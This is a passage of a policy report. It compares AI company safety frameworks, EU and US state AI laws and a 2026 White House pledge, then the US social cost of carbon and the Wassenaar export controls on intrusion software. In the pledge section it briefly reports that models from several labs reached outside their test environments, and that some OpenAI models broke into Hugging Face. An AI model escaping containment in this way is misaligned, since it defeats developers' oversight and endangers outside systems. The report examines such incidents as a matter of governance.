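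The network also has no say over the NSA's classified tests, which determine whether a model is "covered" in the United States. Nobody outside the American government can examine those tests, so shared methods can't settle a disagreement with them.

The US and EU also use different standards of risk. CAISI focuses on demonstrable risks, which works if testers can demonstrate a danger before somebody exploits it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights or society as a whole. The two approaches fit together well for hacking, because testers can demonstrate the danger early on a simulated network. They differ more over harms that can't be staged in a laboratory, mainly because CAISI's evaluations are about national security and the Act covers much more.

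CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with the AI Office's work. As written, the duty applies only to rules that are "burdensome and unnecessary", so it needn't cover a European rule that test results show to be useful. If American officials apply it to the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models, the two mandates conflict, because one treats those requirements as necessary and the other as unnecessary. CAISI would then have a reason to prefer findings that make American models look safe. The Commerce Department could avoid this by having its trade officials oppose foreign rules and leaving CAISI to test models.

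## Company safety commitments and the laws built on them

Government testers can measure how well a model hacks, but its developer usually decides how much hacking ability is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to make that decision in advance and to stop if they couldn't make a model safe enough. The European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of the promise into law. Over the same period, the biggest developers have made their own commitments depend more on what their competitors do.

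### What the companies promised at Seoul

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It checks how close its models are to those thresholds, explains how it will keep the risk below them, and publishes all this in a safety framework. It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards can't keep the risk below the thresholds.

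*Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024) lists the companies that signed the safety commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have since released some of the strongest open models, are not on the list. The commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain why.

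The promise works only if tests reveal dangerous abilities before they do harm, safeguards are ready in time, and the company accepts the losses that come with stopping.

Evaluations can miss abilities, and the thresholds are getting harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

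The second condition depends partly on how often a company tests its models and how long it needs to build new safeguards. If it tests every T months and needs S months to build safeguards, a model could pass the warning level the day after a test, so that level must be at least T + S months of progress below the dangerous one. A company that tests every three months and needs six months to build safeguards therefore needs a margin of at least nine months of progress. If progress then becomes twice as fast, a nine-month margin lasts only four and a half months.

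Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a margin of this kind at a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company admitted that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish the margin, and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which was a sensible reason, but by the formula above the longer interval required a larger margin.

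The third condition depends on competitors. A company that stops gives up sales and may lose staff and investors to one that carries on.

### When a competitor goes first

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

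Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its industry recommendations covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Developers of such models should have to make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself, but it writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It commits to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

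The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company can do that, so the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

Since 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 makes that exception the basis of the whole policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", though the footnote meant the old policy was not quite unconditional.

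OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they benefit society much less if only one company adopts them.

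| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, loss of control |
| When a model reaches a threshold | Company carries out its own plans and reports on the risk | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | Review of the safety case before release |
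| If competitors do less | No commitment to the industry-wide standard | May lower its requirements, under conditions | Some safeguards may depend on others adopting them |

The thresholds also differ in how precisely anyone could check them. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. In its example, compute and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models improve ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold improvement. This threshold is specific, but the company would know it had crossed it only after the acceleration had begun or was clearly on the way.

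### What the competitor clauses assume

These clauses assume that once a reckless competitor has released a dangerous model, a second one adds little risk. That depends on how much the risks overlap. Suppose two companies each release an equally unprotected model that would create a 10% chance of catastrophe by itself. The total stays near 10% if the same terrorists would use either model, but rises to 19% if the two risks are independent. With five such companies and independent risks, it reaches 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

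Overlap is fairly plausible for misuse, since someone looking for instructions needs only one source. It is much less plausible for a model that sabotages its own developer's research, because each company runs its own models on its own computers. A clause limited to misuse would therefore be easier to defend than one that covers every danger.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. But every company can see itself as the careful one. If each relaxes its safeguards because another might, they can all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted.

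The Seoul promise is in tension with the competitor clauses, because the promise is worth keeping if a company makes the world safer by stopping alone, and the clauses are justified if stopping alone does little good. Both work as designed only while no serious competitor behaves recklessly, and the clauses are unnecessary in that case.

### The European code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, closely follows the Seoul structure. It applies to models with systemic risk. A company that signs must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before it puts a model on the market, it must also send the office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

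Companies have to cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. For these dangers they define measurable "systemic risk tiers", based at least partly on what a model can do. They include at least one tier that none of their models has reached. They decide what would make the risk at each tier acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not proceed as planned and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

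Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Very few other AI rules require anyone to state how fast they expect models to improve. If a company forecast in January that it would reach a tier in two years and then reached it in six months, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that its safeguards were on schedule.

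The code requires companies to use independent outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception is realistic in a young field, but companies could come to rely on it routinely.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list of signatories that the Commission published that August included no Chinese companies. Meta and Zhipu had both promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds, so companies willing to commit to thresholds were not always willing to let a regulator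 see how they applied them.

A competitor clause fits badly with the code, which makes the decision to proceed depend on the risks of the company's own model. A company might try to count its competitors' releases when it defines acceptable risk, but it would have to justify that to the EU's AI Office, whose officials can now challenge it.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does about models that reach them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of risks from models it uses internally.

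New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban came closest to the Seoul promise to stop, but the later amendments removed it.

| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk threshold | The company, with review by the AI Office | The company | The company |
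| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it promised in March to stop at a certain threshold and found in June that stopping would be expensive, it could legally change the threshold as long as it published the change and explained why.

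The safety policy a company publicizes may not be the document the state enforces. Anthropic notes in its policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. This may just be careful drafting, since the law defines catastrophic risk more precisely than Anthropic does. But anyone who wants to know which promises the company can be fined for breaking has to read both the policy and the compliance frameworks.

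The federal government has tried several times to override state laws of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress as still at an impasse in September 2026, and the California law remains in force.

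### The pledge of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, while OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. All six companies except Nvidia had been among the original 16 at Seoul.

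The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
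- An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The wording about unintended break-ins came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

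Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and has no enforcement mechanism.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East | Six American companies |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None |
| Promise to stop | Yes, if safeguards can't keep risk below the thresholds | None, but companies must fix problems |
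| Publication | A safety framework and updates on how the company applies it | Not among the four layers |
| Outside checks | Where appropriate | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Role of the board | Not specified | An independent committee oversees the controls |

The pledge is stronger than the Seoul text on who checks a company's safety controls, but much weaker on what those controls must achieve. Its auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company that intended to block half of all dangerous requests, and did, could pass. Under the Seoul text, the company would at least have to say how much risk was too much. The two would work better together, with an outside auditor checking the controls against a published threshold.

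Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards to audit against are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

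No one yet decides who is fit to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is fair because the developer chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

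SB 53 could give the pledge some legal force, because California could fine a company that wrote the four layers into its framework under the law and then ignored them. The pledge is compatible with the state laws and differs from them mostly in purpose, since the pledge concerns a company's internal checks and the laws concern informing the public. They would conflict if Congress used the pledge as a reason to override the state laws. Overriding them on that basis would make sense only if companies kept their promises without legal enforcement.

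### Whether companies keep their promises

The best study of whether companies keep their commitments covers an earlier set, the eight that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific actions and scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had taken them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

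The scores are based on public evidence, so they measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security would get zero if it never described that security, and companies have decent reasons not to describe it in detail. The low score for securing model weights therefore doesn't prove that the weights were badly protected. But a promise that no outsider can check isn't much use to the public, and the study recommends that companies disclose verifiable evidence.

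*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the Seoul frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. The criteria are demanding for documents about a new technology, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The gap between each company's score and 52% is harder to excuse, because other AI companies had already put the missing practices in writing.

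In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The *New York Times* account that Duball cites is more serious, because a framework can't do much about a warning that managers ignore. According to the account, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before some of those models broke into Hugging Face, and executives had wanted testing to go faster.

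### Learning first, and who sets the threshold

The main defence of voluntary commitments is that nobody knew in 2023 what a good AI safety law should contain. Companies could try something and fix what didn't work within months, and legislators could then copy the parts that worked. This is roughly what happened. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Several people who welcomed the Seoul text expected this. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said it would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

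Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, makes a similar case for the September pledge. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono calls the pledge a positive step in many ways towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

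The case for learning first was good in 2023 but is weaker in 2026, because experience has already taught companies and legislators that a promise to stop is hard to keep when competitors haven't made the same promise. Another voluntary pledge doesn't solve that problem, especially one with no thresholds and only six signatories.

Critics also object that each company sets its own threshold. If two companies built equally dangerous models, one could withhold its model and the other release it without either breaking a promise. The Seoul text called for input from governments "as appropriate", but left the decision to the companies. The state laws also leave it to them. EU officials can disagree with a company, though they start from the company's own tiers.

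Anthropic largely accepts this objection. It concedes in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. A common threshold would remove most of the need for competitor clauses among the companies it covered. But a company that wanted to relax its safeguards could still point to developers in countries that hadn't adopted the threshold.

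## How US agencies came to share one cost of carbon

Much as AI companies still set their own risk thresholds, US agencies writing rules that affected carbon dioxide emissions once chose their own figures for the harm done by a tonne of the gas, or did not count it. In 2010 the agencies agreed on a common set of values, which they then used in dozens of rules.

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the total future damage from emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. The damage includes lost harvests, flooded property and poorer health. Agencies wanted this figure because a 1993 executive order requires them to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules.

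### Different values for the same tonne

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) lists some of the earlier values. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested $40 or $68 a tonne, depending on how heavily it discounted future damage. The Energy Department used a range of $0 to $20. The Transportation Department used $7 in one proposal, and both $2 and $33 in its fuel economy rule for 2011 vehicles. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the range of the agencies' separate estimates as $0 to $159.

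Some of these gaps reflected differences in scope. The $2 covered damage inside the United States, while the $33 covered damage worldwide. But the $7 was also a domestic figure, for emissions in 2011. The $2 was for 2007 and rose by 2.4% a year, so it had reached only about $2.20 by 2011. One department was therefore using two estimates of the same damage, one about three times the other, though the $7 had a range of $0 to $14, which included both.

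### Why a blank counted as zero

In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, set fuel economy standards for light trucks. It added fuel-saving technology to its model of each manufacturer's fleet until the extra cost equalled the extra benefit. It put dollar values on noise, congestion and energy security, but not on carbon dioxide, because it thought the published estimates varied too much.

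Environmental groups and states challenged the standards. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the omission was arbitrary. NHTSA's lawyer had admitted that the estimates started at $3 per ton of carbon, but argued that the agency had assigned "no value" rather than a value of zero. The judges wrote, "We fail to see the difference." The standards rested on an unstated assumption that carbon dioxide does no damage, which even the agency's lawyer wouldn't defend.

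The omission could easily have changed the result. NHTSA put the challengers' suggested values at 10 to 22 cents per gallon of petrol. It expected the 2011 standard to save 2.8 billion gallons, so the missing benefit was $280 million to $616 million before discounting. NHTSA had estimated the standard's total net benefit at $461 million.

The court ordered NHTSA to include a value, but didn't choose one or tell other agencies to use the same one. According to GAO, the EPA and the Energy and Transportation departments then used a variety of their own estimates in their analyses, so the values remained inconsistent.

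### How the working group built its values

Two White House offices, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Council of Economic Advisers, convened the working group in 2009. The EPA took part, along with the departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Transportation and the Treasury and four other White House offices, so the agencies that would have to use the values helped choose them. The group began with interim values based on published studies, with a central figure of $19, and then made its own estimates.

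The group used three existing models. Each one converts emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the concentration into warming, and the warming into economic damage. They differ most in the last step:

- DICE, by William Nordhaus, makes damage grow with the square of the temperature increase.
- PAGE, by Chris Hope, treats the rate of growth as uncertain and adds a chance of catastrophe above a certain temperature.
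- FUND, by Richard Tol, adds up effects on sectors such as farming and health in 16 regions. Some effects are benefits, since extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow.

The group left these differences alone and standardised three inputs. All the models used the same probabilities for how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles, with a median of 3°C. They also used the same five scenarios for population, income and emissions, taken from a Stanford modelling exercise, and the same discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5% a year.

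The discount rate determines how much future damage counts today. At 2.5%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $8.46. At 3% it counts as $5.20, and at 5% as only 76 cents. The group found no consensus on the right rate, so it kept three.

To value a tonne, analysts ran each model twice, adding a small amount of emissions the second time. They discounted the difference in damage to the year of the emissions and divided it by the number of extra tonnes. Three models, five scenarios and three discount rates produced 45 sets of results. The group gave every model and scenario equal weight and published average values for 2010 of $5, $21 and $35 a tonne, at rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%. It added a fourth value of $65, the 95th percentile at 3%, to represent worse damage than expected. All four are in 2007 dollars and rise over time.

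The central value of $21 is roughly the average of three models' estimates. Across the five scenarios, at a 3% discount rate, DICE gives an average of about $28, PAGE about $30 and FUND about $6. The agencies hadn't settled which model was right, but they agreed to use the average of all three in the meantime.

### Two rules under one value

A hypothetical car rule would cut emissions by 4 million tonnes at a cost of $60 million after subtracting its other benefits, or $15 a tonne. A hypothetical power plant rule would cut them by 10 million tonnes for $300 million, or $30 a tonne.

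| Value per tonne | Climate benefit of the car rule | Climate benefit of the power plant rule |
|---|---|---|
| $2 for cars, $40 for power plants | $8 million, fails | $400 million, passes |
| $5 for both | $20 million, fails | $50 million, fails |
| $21 for both | $84 million, passes | $210 million, fails |
| $35 for both | $140 million, passes | $350 million, passes |
| $65 for both | $260 million, passes | $650 million, passes |

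When agencies use separate values, the government rejects the cheap cut and pays for the expensive one. A common value, even a badly wrong one, can't produce that result, because any value high enough to justify $30 a tonne also justifies $15. But a common value doesn't settle whether the power plant rule is worthwhile. The rule fails at $21 and passes at $35, so the group urged agencies to consider the full range of values.

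### How the group decided and what it recorded

GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) describes an informal group that made its main decisions by consensus. Once members had agreed on the inputs, EPA officials calculated the values. Participants generally thought the final document addressed their comments on the drafts. The group was not required to keep records of its meetings, so the published document is the main account of what it decided.

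That document describes the uncertainty in its estimates fairly openly. It shows the results for each model and scenario, including a few below zero, and lists damage that none of the models includes, such as ocean acidification. It also warns that the models extrapolate from moderate warming to much higher temperatures. The group set a preliminary goal of revisiting the values within two years, or when much better models became available.

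The 2013 revision, made after the modellers had updated their work, raised the values by about 50%. At a hearing of the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee (2013), a member took the increase as a sign that the first estimate had been wrong. Critics in Congress called the process "a black box", according to Inside Climate News' *Government Auditors Say ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Is by the Book*, and some of them asked for the GAO review. The auditors made no recommendations, but they didn't judge the quality of the group's approach either, so their review is decent evidence that the process was orderly but not that the values were right.

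People could already comment on the estimates when an agency used them in a proposed rule. In November 2013, OMB invited comments on the estimates themselves, and it published its reply in *Social Cost of Carbon* (2015).

The group also asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to improve its method. *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), their report, recommended dividing the calculation into four modules: population, income and emissions; climate; damage; and discounting. Specialists could then check or replace one module at a time. The Academies also proposed an update roughly every five years. Each would start with a peer-reviewed draft, go out for public comment and end with an independent panel identifying improvements for the next update.

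### Abolished, revived and abolished again

The Academies published their advice in January 2017. In March, President Trump disbanded the group by executive order and withdrew its estimates. President Biden revived it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in January 2025. The table uses figures from GAO, the group's first document and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The rows use different dollar years and discount rates, so only $60 and $8, and $89 and $140, can be compared directly.

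| Estimate | Value of a tonne emitted in 2030 | Discount rate | Damage counted | Dollar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | $33 | 3% | Worldwide | 2007 |
| Working group, 2016 | $60 | 3% | Worldwide | 2018 |
| EPA, after the 2017 order | $8 | 3% | United States | 2018 |
| Working group, 2021 | $89 | 2.5% | Worldwide | 2020 |
| EPA, 2023 | $140 to $380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide | 2020 |
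| Policy since 2025 | None | – | – | – |

The estimate fell from $60 to $8 mainly because the EPA began counting only damage inside the United States. The change had little to do with climate science, and the EPA kept the same three models. The new figure was 13% of the old one, within the working group's 2010 estimate that 7% to 23% of worldwide damage would fall on the United States. The two administrations disagreed mainly about purpose, specifically whose losses should count. The EPA also replaced the 2.5% and 5% discount rates with 7%, while keeping 3%. At 7%, the value in a 2019 power plant rule was about $1.

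Agencies continued to share values after 2017. NHTSA and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, both used the EPA's new figures. But the planned updates stopped, and OMB told GAO that no federal agency was responsible for carrying out the Academies' recommendations. The EPA drew on those recommendations in 2023 for its own estimates, best known for a figure of $190 a tonne.

The 2025 order went further than the first. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, announced that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate. He told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions even when case law requires them to measure the quantity. He said the uncertainties were too great, an argument close to the one NHTSA lost with in 2008. If an appeals court's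 precedent requires a dollar value, agencies are to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow such a ruling in other cases.

In February 2026 the EPA also repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which were among the rules where the cost of carbon mattered most. With them it repealed the finding they were based on, that these gases endanger the public (Federal Register, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

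An agreement that depends on executive orders can keep agencies consistent with one another while a president supports it. It does much less to keep them consistent over time, because a rule that looks worthwhile at a carbon cost of $60 a tonne is easy to repeal once that value falls to $8. The Congressional Research Service notes that the lower values played a role in several rules that repealed or revised earlier ones.

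Congress could write a value or a method into law. A method would probably stay useful longer, because a fixed number would be hard to correct when the models improved. In 2020 GAO identified nine states that called for using the working group's values in their own decisions, and none that used the newer, lower ones.

### One error in every rule

Critics object that a shared number spreads any mistake to every rule that uses it. The Federalist Society's *The Social Cost of Carbon* calculates that the 2013 revision added about $100 billion a year to the estimated cost of US emissions, an increase that favoured more regulation by several agencies at once. Lewis (2023), writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, argues that the 2010, 2013, 2016 and 2021 documents all used implausible emissions scenarios. *Climate Risks and Carbon Prices* (2012), by contrast, treats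 $21 as far too low.

Separate values would give some protection against error. If ten agencies made independent errors of about $20 each, their average would typically be off by $20/√10, or about $6. But the agencies' earlier estimates all came from the same academic literature, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. Even if the average were good, the government would reject some cheap emissions cuts and pay for expensive ones.

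Defenders of a shared value also argue that a published range and a schedule for revision make mistakes easier to see and correct. Anyone reading the 2010 document could see that FUND's estimates were about a fifth of those from the other two models, and both groups of critics knew which assumptions to attack. Those assumptions would have been much harder to find if they had been scattered through the analyses of separate rules. The 2013 revision shows that corrections happened. But if Lewis is right about the emissions scenarios, critics could point to an error for over a decade without getting it fixed.

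### Which features did the work

The Ninth Circuit's ruling gave agencies a legal reason to put a value on carbon emissions. Its effect outlasted the interagency group, as agencies still used a value after 2017, but a president could comply with it by setting that value at $1 a tonne. Agencies had replaced their separate values with common ones because they agreed on the inputs within the group, which was also the easiest part of the arrangement to abolish.

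The explicit ranges let people who disagreed about models and discount rates sign the same document. They also let readers see in 2017 that the new value came from counting different losses. The update schedule led to one substantial correction, in 2013, but lapsed after the group disbanded because no agency was required to follow it.

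## How export rules on hacking software were corrected

Export rules on hacking software are harder to change than the cost of carbon that US agencies shared only while the president supported it, because the export rules start from a list that dozens of countries have to agree on. In 2013 those countries added surveillance tools to the list, but their wording also covered much of what security researchers send each other to get software flaws repaired. The countries took four years to correct the wording, and the United States took almost four more to write a rule based on the correction.

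### A list that each country applies for itself

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the EU, but not China. Members usually meet every December and decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, so any member can block a change.

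The list has no legal force until a country puts it into its own law. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that South Africa's law referred to the 2010 list, so later additions had no effect there, while Israel, which isn't a member, automatically adopts each new version. Sellers can still export a listed item, but only if their government grants a licence.

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the 2013 addition back to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated new controls on "intrusion software" and on systems for monitoring internet traffic. According to testimony at a congressional hearing (House Oversight Committee, *Wassenaar*, 2016), the intended targets included products from Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and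 Vupen in France.

Intrusion software meant, roughly, software designed to get past a computer's defences and then either take data or make the computer follow an outsider's instructions. The members controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate this software, and the technology needed to develop it. They didn't control the software itself, because anybody with a phone might be carrying some without knowing it.

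### A flaw reported from Poland

Iain Mulholland, a security engineer at the software company VMware, described at the hearing how a report of one flaw in its products reached the engineers who could repair it. The researcher who reported the flaw was in Poland and worked for a Dutch company. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the repair were in India. Researchers often send sample code that demonstrates a flaw to help engineers understand the problem quickly.

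Under the 2013 wording, sharing that information would have required separate licences to send it from Poland to the Netherlands, Poland to the United States, the Netherlands to the United States, and the United States to Canada. VMware would have needed several more to show it to foreign employees in its American offices. Licences can take months to get, and the requirement wouldn't have slowed an attacker who already knew about the flaw.

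Congress had supported both sides of this conflict. A 2014 defence law required officials to develop a policy for controlling the spread of "cyber weapons". In December 2015, another law encouraged companies and the government to share information about threats as fast as possible. Export controls restricted knowledge of software flaws as if it were a weapon, while the sharing law was based on the idea that spreading such knowledge makes computers safer.

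These assumptions conflict for an exchange like the Polish one, because a licence requirement makes sense only if delay hurts attackers more than it hurts the people repairing the flaw, and the sharing law makes sense only if delay hurts the repairers more. But the policies' aims were compatible, since a government can stop a company from selling spyware to a dictator and still let researchers report flaws. The conflict came from the policy instrument, as it did in the EU policies that Nilsson and colleagues compared.

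### Comments before the rule took effect

The US Commerce Department normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into a final rule, but its officials had begun to worry that this control was too broad. In May 2015 they published a proposal in the Federal Register and asked for comments, which the law didn't require. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It covered "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers and the tools that companies use to test networks by attacking them. Officials would normally have refused licences for anything that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

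The department received 264 comments. Kevin Wolf, the official in charge of export rules, told Congress that the comments were generally negative. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the main objections: the control covered more than intended, put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and could cripple security research through its restrictions on technology.

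Symantec, a security company, estimated that it would need at least 1,000 new licences, compared with fewer than a dozen at the time, and that each application took about six months to prepare. The proposal's estimate was 58 minutes, but that covered only filling in the form. Symantec had an interest in emphasising the burden, but even at 58 minutes each, 1,000 applications would take about 970 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The delay to urgent repairs would have been a much bigger problem than the paperwork.

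Commerce had consulted its industry advisers before agreeing to the control in 2013, and they hadn't objected. Symantec's witness, Cheri McGuire, said that as far as the company knew, no cybersecurity firms sat on those advisory committees. She also understood that the committees had seen different wording from the text Wassenaar members adopted.

By the January 2016 hearing, 31 members had already applied the control, apparently without controversy. Mulholland thought this was because they had smaller technology industries that the control could damage. Microsoft's witness, Cristin Flynn Goodwin, said 81% of the world's security companies were in the United States. Another likely reason is that no other government had published a proposed rule for comment. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the wording was harmless.

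Commerce dropped its proposal rather than narrowing it. A narrower American rule wouldn't have helped a researcher in Poland who needed a Polish licence. In a letter of 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States had asked the other members to remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*.

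### Security experts at the negotiations

Mulholland and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security joined the talks as technical experts. Moussouris wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill, that they took part from June 2016 and helped clarify the wording so that it wouldn't disrupt defensive work.

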